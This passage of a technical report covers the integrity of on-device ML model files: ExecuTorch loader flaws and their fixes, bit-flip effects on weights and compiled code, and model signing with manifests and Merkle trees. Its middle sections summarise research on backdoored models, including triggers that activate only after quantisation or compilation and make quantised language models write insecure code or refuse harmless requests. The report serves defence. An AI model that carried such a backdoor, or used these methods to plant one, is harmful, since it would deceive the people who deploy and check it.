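- Memory requests without a limit. One altered file made the test program ask for about 189 billion bytes, which took ten seconds, and then for far more than any computer has.

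One of the endless loops could occur with an undamaged file. XNNPACK's code for converting certain outputs to 64-bit integers used a loop that would stop only when its counter fell below zero, but the counter could not hold negative values. Any model that used this conversion could hang or crash.

The reviewers demonstrated crashes and out-of-bounds writes in the runtime, and inferred from these that an attacker might be able to run code on a device. They demonstrated code execution only in the Python tool. The inference is reasonable, since attackers have often used out-of-bounds writes to take control of programs, but the difficulty of such an attack would depend on the device and its other defences.

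The count of 42 is also a minimum, because the reviewers did not look closely at some backends, including those for Apple's Core ML, Arm's Ethos-U and Qualcomm's chips, or at the code that connects ExecuTorch to Android and iOS. They are convinced that more high-severity problems remain. Public vulnerability records include the same kinds of fault. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-333* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in ExecuTorch's model loading, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026) describes an integer overflow that made the runtime allocate too little memory.

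The reviewers advise developers not to use ExecuTorch to load models from untrusted sources until its validation has improved significantly. This advice matters most for apps that let users import models. A device that runs only its maker's models is at less risk, provided it can verify that a model came from the maker.

### Minimal and full verification

ExecuTorch offers two levels of verification. According to comments in an older version of Meta's source code, the minimal level checks that the header appears correct and adds very little work. The full level, called `InternalConsistency`, checks that the file's internal pointers are consistent and that the data is not cut short or obviously corrupted, which takes longer for more complex programs. According to the comments, it may miss some corruption but "should guard against illegal memory operations during parsing". The minimal level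 is the default in that version.

At the time of the review, the minimal level did not check the offset to the root table. Cygan and colleagues crashed the runtime with a 64-byte file whose root offset pointed far beyond the end of the file. Requesting full verification did not always help, because developers could leave the verifier out of the compiled runtime to save space. The runtime then logged that verification was not available and loaded the file anyway, so a developer who had requested the check could easily believe it was running.

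Full verification also did not cover the contents of a delegate's block. At the time of the review, XNNPACK read its own FlatBuffer inside that block without verifying it.

Even a complete verifier checks only structure, so it can confirm that a list lies inside the file but not that the runtime can use the values in it. The review includes many such cases. For example, a tensor could have four dimensions but only two entries in the list that gives their order, or the stated number of dimensions could differ from the number actually listed. FlatBuffers also allow a file to omit optional fields, and ExecuTorch crashed in several places where it used such a field without checking that it was present.

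Verification is valid only while the bytes stay the same. Older ExecuTorch files can keep weights inside the FlatBuffer, and the runtime could be made to use that space for inputs. Writing an input there could overwrite the offsets that came after it. The reviewers also cite the documentation of FlatCC, a FlatBuffers tool, which warns that a standard verifier does not detect overlapping tables because the test would take too much computation. Changing a value in one table can therefore corrupt another, even in a file that passed verification.

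### Earlier cases in TensorFlow Lite

TensorFlow Lite had a similar gap between structure and meaning. In its files, each operation refers to its input and output arrays by number, starting from 0. Some operations have optional inputs, and −1 means the input is absent. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for CVE-2020-15211, the loader accepted −1 for every operation, even for outputs and required inputs. The runtime could then treat −1 as an ordinary position and read or write just before the start of the list of arrays.

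The flaw was limited because an attacker could reach only that one position. Google fixed it in September 2020 in five release series of TensorFlow. NVD mentions a custom verifier as a workaround, which would allow −1 only where an operation expects it, but recommends upgrading because the list of those operations is easy to get wrong. The standard FlatBuffers verifier would not help, since −1 is a valid integer.

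A later flaw was more serious, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022). A specially made model could cause a write outside an array and overwrite a list that the memory allocator uses. Under some conditions, an attacker could then write to any address. Google fixed the flaw in TensorFlow 2.8.0 and in three older release series.

TensorFlow Lite's C++ interface has long had some functions that build a model directly from a file or buffer, and others that first run the FlatBuffers verifier and any additional verifier the developer supplies. Google's well-known examples for microcontrollers run no verifier. They read the C array in place and check only the schema's version number, so a loader copied from them can detect an outdated format but almost no damage.

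### What Meta fixed

From 27 to 29 April 2026, Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes and found 37 of the 42 issues resolved, three partly resolved and two unresolved.

ExecuTorch now always checks that the root offset lies inside the file, and it includes the full verifier by default. It also runs new checks when loading a program, including one for array sizes that would wrap. XNNPACK verifies its own FlatBuffer. The runtime counts the instructions it executes and stops with an error at a fixed limit, so a jump instruction that targets itself cannot loop forever.

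Many of the fixes turn a crash into an error that the app can handle. This matters on a phone or robot, where a crash in the model loader can stop the whole program. Other projects make similar changes. ONNX Runtime's *Validate NodeArg creation*, for example, describes a check that rejects a certain kind of malformed model that could previously crash the runtime.

The partly resolved issues are:

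- Memory requests. The runtime rejects negative sizes but sets no upper limit, so a bad file can still exhaust the device's memory.
- Compiler warnings. Meta has removed some of them.
- Weights inside the FlatBuffer. This is the only high-severity issue that remains partly open. Open-source builds now refuse files that store weights this way, but Meta's internal builds still accept them. Meta plans to stop using them there too.

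Both unresolved issues are low severity and concern XNNPACK. Meta chose not to fix the endless search for the next operation because the fault is in XNNPACK's code, which Google maintains. It has also not limited the dimensions of XNNPACK's arrays, because it is unclear what a reasonable limit would be.

These results apply to the source code. Apps and device firmware usually contain their own copies of the runtime, so each one stays vulnerable until its developer rebuilds it with the new version and users install the update.

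### Outcomes by place of damage

The table shows what typically happens when different parts of a package are wrong. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the fixes that followed the ExecuTorch review.

| Damaged part | Typical outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ELF header of a shared library | Clean refusal | The loader compares it with fixed values |
| Machine code in a shared library | Crash, silent acceptance, or execution of an attacker's code | The loader does not examine the code |
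| Magic bytes of a `.pte` or `.ptd` file | Clean refusal | The loader compares them with fixed values |
| Missing end of a `.pte` or `.ptd` file | Clean refusal | The header implies a greater length, if it records the size of the data |
| Root offset of a `.pte` file | Before: crash. After: clean refusal | Minimal verification did not check it |
| Segment offset so large that the sum wraps | Before: crash or read outside the file. After: clean refusal | The wrapped sum passed the test |
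| Array dimensions so large that the size wraps | Before: memory corruption. After: clean refusal | The loader calculated too small a size |
| Size of a working buffer | Crash when memory runs out | The runtime sets no upper limit |
| Jump that points to itself | Before: endless loop. After: error during execution | The runtime did not count instructions |
| Circular order of operations in XNNPACK's block | Endless loop | Unresolved |
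| Weights, or the scale that converts them | Silent acceptance | Almost any value is valid |
| Padding | Silent acceptance, usually with no effect | The runtime does not use it |

Weights make up most of a typical package, so a random change is most likely to land in a part that the loader does not check. Better verification would reduce crashes and memory corruption, which are the more dangerous results of a deliberate attack on the loader, but the loader would still silently accept damaged files almost as often as before.

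A loader that cleanly rejects a damaged file can also leave the device without a working model. A camera that rejects a damaged update needs a previous version to return to, or at least a way to report that it has stopped detecting people.

### Whether small devices can skip verification

The main argument for skipping verification is space. Leaving out the verifier saves 20 KiB, about 5 per cent of the flash that Ascani and Cremon's person detector and its code occupy. That may determine whether a program fits on a small chip. Full verification also slows loading, but not inference afterwards.

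The risk is lower when the model is part of the firmware. Someone who can rewrite the model there can probably rewrite the code too, and so has little reason to look for a bug in the loader. Cygan and colleagues, who found the unsafe sum in the code that loads models from memory, similarly rated it difficult to exploit because such models usually come from firmware or other trusted storage.

This argument fails once the device accepts new models separately from its firmware. An attacker who controls a model file could then use the loader to take control of the device. A memory error may also do more harm on a small chip than on a phone. Many small chips run all their software in one shared memory space, so a stray write can change a motor setting or a security flag without causing a crash.

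Testing the root offset takes only a few instructions, and the reviewers call it mandatory for memory safety. They suggest writing that check separately if the full verifier is too slow.

A developer can also move most of the checking off the device by running the full verifier on the build computer, then signing the file. If the device checks the signature before the loader reads anything, every file that reaches the loader has already passed verification. This saves the 20 KiB without giving up much protection, as long as the signature covers the whole file and the bytes do not change after the check. Without a signature, leaving out the verifier is hard to justify on a device that accepts model updates, although including it would still not make files from unknown sources safe to load.

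## What a model does when altered weights or code load without an error

Most changes to a packaged model don't stop it from loading, and they affect inference. The harm depends on which bits change. A fault changes bits more or less at random and usually does little harm. An attacker can change the few bits needed to reduce the network to guessing, or replace the whole file with a retrained network that works normally until it receives a particular input.

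### How far one flipped bit moves a number

Many networks on small devices store their weights as 8-bit integers. In *SANAI*, a proposal for protecting weights, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) state that flipping bit j of such an integer, counting from 0, changes it by 2^j. For example, the integer 3 is 00000011 in binary, and flipping bit 0 gives 2. Bit 7 is the sign bit and counts as −128, so flipping it instead gives −128 + 3 = −125. At a scale of 0.02, flipping bit 7 changes the weight from 0.06 to −2.5.

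A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

For 0.5, the exponent is 126 and the fraction is 0. A single flip can have any of these effects:

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
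| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ dominates its sum. Most trained weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 can make any of them extremely large. An 8-bit integer weight stays between −128 and 127 whichever bits flip, so quantisation (storing weights as small integers) makes a network more tolerant of random flips.

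But quantised networks still keep a few values at higher precision, including the biases, which usually take 32 bits each. Suppose a developer converts the 784-128-10 network to 8-bit integers with zero points of 0. Each unit in the first layer adds up 784 products of an input and a weight. No product can exceed 128 × 128 = 16,384 in size, so their sum cannot exceed about 12.8 million in size. Flipping any of the top eight bits of the unit's bias (bits 24 to 31) changes the bias by at least 2^24, or about 16.8 million, which is more than all the inputs together can contribute.

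Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, tested random bit flips on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. A single flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points when it was in a high-precision value and by a median of 0 when it was in an 8-bit weight.

### Scattered errors and chosen errors

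Abumandour and colleagues also flipped up to 64 randomly chosen bits in each of ten networks, and the median accuracy of most of them hardly changed. In the six smaller networks, which classify images or speech, 8-bit weights hold between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of the bits, so a random flip nearly always hits an 8-bit weight. The exception was DS-CNN, a 22,600-parameter network that recognises spoken commands, whose accuracy fell to chance level in a third of the runs. It keeps 9.7 per cent of its bits in 32-bit values, and 64 flips are also a much larger share of the bits in such a small network. Reassuring results from large networks may therefore not apply to microcontrollers.

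Rahaman and colleagues tested an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network normally scores about 95 per cent, and guessing scores 10 per cent. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing by the time random errors affected 8 per cent of the bits in the tested layers. An attack that chose which bits to flip reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 10.1 per cent with 500 flips, or about one bit in 180,000.

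The attack was allowed 500 bit flips, but far fewer can be enough to ruin a network's accuracy. When Abumandour and colleagues let an older attack flip any bit it selected, ResNet-18 and three other networks were reduced to guessing within 6 to 19 flips. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), attacks limited to between one and ten chosen flips reduced accuracy by an average of 89 per cent for ResNet-18 and 82 per cent for a vision transformer, a different type of image network. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in embedded networks, lists an earlier result in which a 32-bit floating-point network lost over 90 per cent of its accuracy after one specific flip. Some networks withstand more flips. In tests by Rahaman and colleagues, ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, still scored 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 500 chosen flips.

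These attacks usually require the attacker to know the weights. Abumandour and colleagues showed that an attacker without this knowledge can instead flip random bits anywhere in the high-precision values. At most 32 such flips reduced each of the six smaller networks to the accuracy of random guessing in at least 89.8 per cent of runs. One of the six performs the same Visual Wake Words task as the person detector described earlier. A Rowhammer attack on a real server reduced that network's median accuracy from 85.4 to 50.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Rowhammer works on DRAM, the main memory of phones and computers, so a microcontroller that reads its weights from flash is not exposed to it, but any other fault in the same bits would do equal damage.

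**Error rates and numbers of flips.** Engineers often describe random errors by the fraction of bits that flip, but the same rate produces more flips in a larger network. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that ResNet-50, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, kept its accuracy up to a rate of 10⁻⁹. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, or 410 million bits, so this rate produces less than one flip in the weights on average. The network usually escapes damage at that rate, but the result is weak evidence of how many flips it could absorb.

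Two language models in the same study lost accuracy at bit-flip rates roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower. Size probably explains much of this gap, because the larger model has roughly 8 billion weights, about 300 times as many as ResNet-50. Results also varied widely between trials at the same rate, depending on whether a flip hit an important exponent bit. An average accuracy can therefore hide a few devices that fail completely.

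Bit flips also accumulate in weights that stay in RAM, as *SPINE* (2026) points out for quantised networks on edge processors such as those in satellites. Only some flips cause wrong predictions, but all of them remain until the device reloads the weights. Reloading from flash fixes the weights only if the copy in flash is intact.

A damaged image classifier may give the same answer to every picture, which users would soon notice. Damage to a language model can be harder to see. Rahaman and colleagues repeated two published attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 per cent. The first attack flipped ten bits, which lowered the model's score from 71 to 27 per cent and made it produce gibberish. The second flipped 160 bits and lowered the score from 70 to 37 per cent, but the model's text stayed fluent,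 so someone who only checked that it wrote sensible sentences would miss the damage.

### One changed bit in compiled code

Chen and colleagues, whose Rowhammer work on shared libraries appears earlier, also measured how much of a compiled network's code is vulnerable to bit flips. They studied 16 executables, 14 built with TVM and two with Glow. Fifteen held image classifiers for CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and one held a network that generates images of digits. The researchers flipped the code's bits one at a time and counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it reduced a classifier to guessing, or severely distorted the generator's output, without crashing the program.

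The study reports an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per executable, although its counts for individual executables average about 16,830. Between 0.52 and 7.54 per cent of the code bits tested were vulnerable. The image generator had the highest share, and no classifier exceeded 3.14 per cent. In one classifier, flipping a single bit lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 11 per cent.

Flipping a single bit in the code can have a large effect because the same instructions process many weights. In one reported case, a flip made a comparison always give the same result, so every thread skipped its part of a layer's arithmetic. In another, a flip shifted where the program wrote its results by two bytes. The next step still read four-byte numbers from the original positions and got values as large as 100 million.

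Bit flips can also bias a model towards one answer. Of 9,803 vulnerable bits in a digit classifier, 7,699 made "1" the most common answer when flipped, whatever the picture showed. A similar fault in a person detector could make it keep reporting an empty room when people are present.

To test whether an attacker could use these bits, Chen and colleagues attacked nine of the executables five times each on a computer with ordinary DDR4 memory. They needed an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. The first flip was enough in 71.1 per cent of the runs and three in 95.6 per cent, and no program crashed.

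**Why quantisation does not help.** The table compares ordinary and quantised versions of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that Chen and colleagues built with TVM.

| Network | Version | Vulnerable code bits | Share of code bits | Average flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 8,091 | 2.59% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Quantised | 15,846 | 2.17% | 1.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 32-bit | 23,136 | 2.56% | 1.4 |
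| GoogLeNet | Quantised | 11,588 | 0.84% | 1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 32-bit | 35,109 | 2.66% | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Quantised | 13,944 | 0.52% | 1.6 |

Quantisation lowers the share of vulnerable bits, but it adds code to convert numbers between formats, so thousands of vulnerable bits remain. It limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, but doesn't stop a flip from making the program skip a calculation or read the wrong part of memory.

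**Accidental changes to code.** Random faults rarely hit a network's code because it is much smaller than the weights. The 32-bit ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights, or 752 million bits, against about 312,000 bits of tested code. A random flip is about 2,400 times as likely to land in the weights as in the tested code.

Random changes appear to do even less harm in general-purpose libraries than in compiled networks. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a library of mathematical routines, while ResNet-50 was classifying photographs. Only 85 of the changes lowered accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. One likely reason is that a network uses only a small part of a general library, whereas a compiler produces code for that network alone.

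One change to a shared library can affect every network that depends on it. Yan and colleagues describe FrameFlip, an earlier attack that did this by flipping a single bit. A hash of the packaged model would not reveal the change, because the library is outside the package.

### Why secret weights do not protect the code

Networks with the same structure can share identical code, including its weak points. Chen and colleagues found that about half of the vulnerable bits in one executable were also vulnerable in others with the same structure but different weights. Three versions of ResNet-50 built with TVM, which recognised everyday objects, digits and clothing, had 4,334 vulnerable bits in common.

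An attacker who knows a network's structure can find vulnerable bits by studying other networks of the same design, without seeing the victim's weights. Bits that were vulnerable in ten such networks also worked against the victim about 70 per cent of the time, versus about 2 per cent for randomly chosen bits. Many products use a published structure and keep only the weights confidential, and their developers may not realize that an attacker can do precise damage to compiled code without the weights.

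The study has limits that matter for edge devices. Its shared-server setting is unusual for a camera or a microcontroller but resembles a phone with many apps. All the networks process small images, because the compilers' support for language models was immature. The counts come from Intel-type processors, and the researchers report only preliminary signs of the same weakness on Arm chips.

The experiments also used the older TVM 0.9.0. TVM now puts the order of operations in bytecode by default, so some of the fragile bits may have moved out of the code section. The general finding is more likely to hold for newer versions than the percentages are, because any compiled network needs instructions that compute addresses and control loops.

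### Replacement models that misbehave only on chosen inputs

An accuracy test will usually reveal random damage to a network, but it may not reveal a backdoor. A network with a backdoor gives wrong answers only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a particular pattern in an image.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*. They collected 38,387 Android apps, extracted 89 models and selected 11 image classifiers whose purpose they could identify, including ones for recognising traffic signs, banknotes and pneumonia. They had no access to the original training data, so they gathered their own images and retrained each model to respond to a trigger too faint for people to notice.

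The backdoor attack by Wei and colleagues lowered average accuracy on images without the trigger from 91.22 to 91.15 per cent. When the trigger was present, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.38 per cent of the time. The older DeepPayload attack lowered ordinary accuracy to 87.90 per cent and succeeded 83.88 per cent of the time. It also adds operations that are visible in the network's structure. Wei and colleagues kept the structure the same, so a loader that checks only form would accept their files.

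An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to detect a fall of 0.07 percentage points, which is seven extra mistakes on 10,000 images. The score of a model with 91 per cent accuracy varies by about 0.3 points, or 30 images, between test sets of that size by chance alone. Five of the 11 models became more accurate on ordinary images, probably because retraining gave them more examples to learn from.

Some replacements are easier to detect. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell from 90.06 to 85.26 per cent. When the researchers attacked four standard networks on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 2.7 to 8.8 percentage points. A developer could notice these losses only by testing the altered copy, and developers rarely run accuracy tests on devices they have already sold. The experiments used image files on a server, so they do not show how reliably a phone's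 camera would capture such a faint trigger.

Bit flips in memory can also create a backdoor. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes an earlier method that needs only one flipped bit in the whole model. This is harder to do in real memory, because few cells are vulnerable and the attack may flip other bits too. If one of those other bits is an exponent or sign bit of a 32-bit weight, accuracy can collapse and reveal the attack.

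### Backdoors that appear after quantisation or compilation

A developer may test a model in one form and ship it in another, such as testing it at full precision and shipping it quantised. Quantisation rounds different weights to the same value. With a scale of 0.02, weights of 0.011 and 0.029 are both stored as the integer 1, which stands for 0.02. Many different full-precision networks therefore produce the same quantised network, and a network that behaves well at full precision may behave badly once quantised.

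Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked GGUF, a family of formats for running language models on personal computers. Their models looked harmless in full precision and misbehaved once quantised. The effect was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies similar attacks on translation and political analysis, with small edge computers among the intended devices. It also considers users picking a quantisation method the attacker did not expect, which can suppress the backdoor in some cases and restore it in others.

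Compilation can have the same effect without rounding the weights to integers. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster, which can change the result of floating-point calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0 because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much compilation changed the outputs of ordinary networks. The differences were about one millionth or less and did not change any answer on 100 test inputs. The researchers then built six networks in which a difference this small can activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors gave results similar to those for clean models. After compilation with unmodified versions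 of TVM, PyTorch's compiler or ONNX Runtime, the trigger worked 96.6 to 100 per cent of the time. The compiled and uncompiled models still agreed on at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary inputs, so comparing their answers on those inputs would not have exposed the backdoor.

A backdoor could also target a single combination of compiler and processor. One network's backdoor worked 99.79 per cent of the time when PyTorch's compiler built the network for a GPU, but stayed at chance level in five other combinations. A developer who tested this network on a CPU and shipped it for a GPU would find nothing wrong. The experiments used server hardware, but the backdoor also worked with IREE, a compiler that developers use for embedded devices too.

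Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found input patterns that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original. They searched for inputs where the two highest scores were almost equal, so that even a tiny numerical difference could change which one was higher. Ordinary users would seldom meet such inputs, and the result does not mean that the 31 models contain deliberate backdoors.

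A signature does not help if the developer has unknowingly signed a backdoored file. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), which tests five backdoor defences at three levels of precision, argues that checking a model before deployment is unsound if backdoors still work after quantisation but the defences do not. Developers therefore need to test the final file on the type of hardware that will run it. Even that test can miss a backdoor if none of its inputs contains the trigger.

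## Hashes and signatures on model files

A loader accepts almost any number as a weight, so format checks miss most altered weights. A hash can detect them because it depends on every byte in the file. Changing the stored 2.0 to −2.0 in the `.ptd` example would give the file a different hash. A digital signature on the hash shows that the holder of a particular private key approved those exact bytes.

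### From the developer's folder to the device

The developer carries out the first four steps of signing and the device carries out the rest:

1. The developer lists every file the device will need.
2. A program hashes each file and writes the hash next to the file's path. The resulting list is the manifest.
3. The program puts the manifest into a fixed form and signs it with the developer's private key.
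4. The developer ships the files together with the manifest and the signature.
5. The device checks the signature on the manifest, using a public key it already holds.
6. The device hashes the files it received and compares each result with the manifest.
7. The device loads the model only if the signature is valid and every hash matches.

Step 3 needs a fixed form because a signature covers exact bytes. If two programs wrote the same entries in different orders or with different spacing, a signature on one version would fail verification on the other.

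Checking the signature before hashing the files gives the same result as the reverse order but saves work, because the device can reject a forged manifest before reading gigabytes of weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, also recommends that the model's user decide in advance which signers to accept. Without such a rule, the device would accept a model with a valid signature from anyone.

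The public key has to reach the device by a safer route than the model does. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, developers download the company's certificate, which contains its public key, from NVIDIA's server. That is reasonable on a workstation, but if a camera fetched the key from the same server as each update, anyone who took over the server could replace both the key and the model. A manufacturer can avoid this by building the key into the firmware, where secure boot can protect the key and the software that checks signatures.

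### Why one manifest has to cover every file

Suppose a developer exports the 784-128-10 network from TVM in split form and signs `mlp_cpu.so` and `model_params.npz` separately. In release 1, the library scales pixel values from 0–255 to the range 0 to 1. For release 2, the developer retrains the network and changes the library to scale pixels to the range −1 to 1. A pixel of 128 becomes about 0.50 in release 1 and about 0.00 in release 2. With a weight of 0.8, it adds about 0.40 to a unit's sum under the old scaling and almost nothing under the new one.

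A device that holds release 2's library and release 1's weights would therefore compute incorrect results. Both signatures would still be valid, because the developer signed both files. If the developer signs one manifest per release instead, release 2's manifest contains the hash of release 2's weights, and the old weights fail the comparison. The manifest protects a label list, a file of quantisation scales or an accelerator's settings in the same way. It can also list the runtime and the mathematical libraries, which a hash of the package doesn't cover.

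The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a single signed manifest for this reason, and so that users don't have to fetch and check several signatures. It accepts one hash over the whole model for small models. Separate hashes suit larger models because a computer can calculate them in parallel and a user can check only the files they need. For example, a model hub may offer the same network in several formats, but a device uses only one.

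The manifest also needs to pair each hash with a file path, to tie the file to its role. A camera might have one network for daylight and another for night, stored in two files of the same structure. If the manifest listed only hashes, someone could swap the two file names and both files would still match a listed hash.

A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest will not detect an extra file beside them, even if the runtime would load it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model hubs could reject packages with unlisted files. On a device, the loader can block any file that the manifest does not list.

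### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree is a way of hashing data in blocks. A program hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. A signature on the root covers all the blocks.

The table shows a worked example for a tree of four blocks, with small numbers in place of real hashes. The toy rule for combining two values is to multiply the left one by 10, add the right one, and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

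| Value | Original data | After block 3 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of blocks 1 to 4 | 12, 45, 70, 33 | 12, 45, 71, 33 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined | 165, remainder 68 | 68, reused |
| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 733, remainder 54 | 743, remainder 64 |
| Root | 734, remainder 55 | 744, remainder 65 |

To check block 3 alone, a device needs the block, the signed root of 55, and two helper values: 33 for block 4 and 68 for the first pair. It hashes block 3 to get 70, combines 70 with 33 to get 54, and combines 68 with 54 to get 55, which matches the signed root. The device never reads blocks 1, 2 or 4. The helper values can come from storage that an attacker controls, because with a real hash function nobody can feasibly find false ones that lead to the right root.

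The saving grows with the size of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models on graphics processors, uses 8,192-byte blocks by default. If the 784-128-10 network's parameters are stored contiguously in layer order, the first layer's 401,408 bytes of weights fill exactly 49 blocks. The remaining 5,672 bytes, which include the ten output biases, go into block 50. The tree's levels then hold 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 values, with padding where a level has an odd number. After correcting the output biases, the developer hashes those 5,672 bytes and six pairs of values instead of all 407,080 bytes, and must also sign the new root.

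A plain manifest can also list block hashes, but an 8 GiB model has 1,048,576 blocks of 8 KiB, so the list would take up 32 MiB at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash tree, checking one block needs 20 helper values, or 640 bytes.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, apply the same idea to successive versions of a model. Their design, which they call incremental measurement, hashes only the layers that an update changes and reuses earlier results for the others. This is safe only if nobody has changed those other layers since the last check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that stored results can go stale and that the store becomes a target for attackers.

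### OpenSSF Model Signing

Developers had no common format for signing models until 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file that contains a manifest of paths and hashes, room for annotations, and a signature over the manifest. Because the signature is separate, OMS works with any model format, including `.pte` files, `.tflite` files and shared libraries.

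Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the reference tool, describes three nested layers. The innermost is a statement listing the path and hash of every file. The next adds the signature, and the outermost adds what a verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate. The tool can also split a large file into pieces and hash each one. It skips Git-related paths by default, so a runtime should never load anything from them.

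Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from their organisation, or Sigstore, a public service that issues certificates valid for a few minutes. Version 1.1 of OpenSSF's model signing project, released in October 2025, added support for keys held in security hardware and for BLAKE3, a faster hash function (OpenSSF, *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project*, 2026).

Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026) that version 1.2 of the project was due soon and version 2 was in preparation. The first release caused trouble for early adopters because it dropped a trial format that some already relied on, so the group wants later versions to stay compatible with earlier ones.

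Version 2 is meant to let one file hold several signed statements about a model, such as a test score or a record that model B is a quantised copy of model A. Each statement now needs its own file, so a model with a long history could collect dozens. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a text file, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. The signatures on the remaining lines would still be valid. Signing a model's files one by one has the same weakness.

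NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. It signs each version just before publication and marks it with a badge. A quarterly status report from OpenSSF also lists IBM and Cohere as adopters of model signing. The OpenSSF podcast describes work with the model hub Kaggle to sign models on upload and verify them on Kaggle's servers.

These signatures protect the model until it reaches a developer, but often do not protect the version sent to devices. NVIDIA's example verifies an ONNX file of DashCamNet, a network for dashboard cameras. Converting that file for a particular chip produces a different file, which NVIDIA's signature does not cover. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks anyone who quantises, retrains or otherwise alters a model to sign the result.

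The reference tool also needs Python 3.9 or later, so it can't run on most microcontrollers. OpenSSF keeps the specification separate from the tool so that others can implement it in languages such as C++ or Rust. Until they do, a manufacturer can verify the OMS signature on the build computer and then sign the finished firmware in a format the chip supports.

### Runtimes leave the check to the application

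None of the loading steps described earlier for ExecuTorch, TensorFlow Lite or TVM checks a digital signature. TensorFlow Lite files contain entries called signatures, but these only name a network's inputs and outputs. The app, the update software or the firmware's startup code has to check digital signatures.

Maruseac told OpenSSF that PyTorch, JAX and others might one day verify a model's signature before loading it and stop if the check fails, which would also protect users who never run a check themselves. He was referring to the large frameworks, not their counterparts for small devices.

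In the meantime, vendors sell tools that add the missing signature check. Thistle, which makes update software for embedded devices, publishes a short Python module for loading LiteRT models, Edge Impulse's `.eim` files and several other kinds of model. The module runs Thistle's verification program on the model file, then calls the framework's own loading function if the signature is valid or raises an error if it is not.

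Developers also have to decide how often to verify a model. OpenSSF recommends doing so each time the model is used. Maruseac described a practice in which users verify a model once after downloading it and then keep it in storage that nobody can alter. Verifying once is enough only if the storage is in fact unalterable, which is hard to ensure on a device that an attacker can open.

### What hashing costs

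Verifying a model takes roughly its size divided by the hashing speed, plus a fixed time to check the signature. The signature check adds little time for a large model because the signature covers only the manifest.

Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8,623 MB. On a 64-core workstation processor, the slowest hash function they timed took 26 seconds, or about 332 MB per second. An ordinary hash function uses the result of each step in the next, so the work of hashing one file cannot be split across cores.

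A Merkle tree removes this limit because its blocks can be hashed independently. On a workstation GPU, the fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The gain was largest for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. It was smaller with SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. A tree's root differs from the ordinary hash of the same data, so the signer and the device must agree beforehand on the block size and tree shape.

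Memory use varied even more than speed. One version of Sentry first copied all the layers into one continuous block, which took an extra 8,623 MB. Another hashed the layers in place and used only 54 MB extra. On an embedded device, where the GPU usually shares memory with the main processor, the copying version could leave too little memory to check a large model.

Gan and Ghodsi did not test any edge hardware. The first row of the table comes from their measurement, and the other rows use assumed speeds to show the arithmetic.

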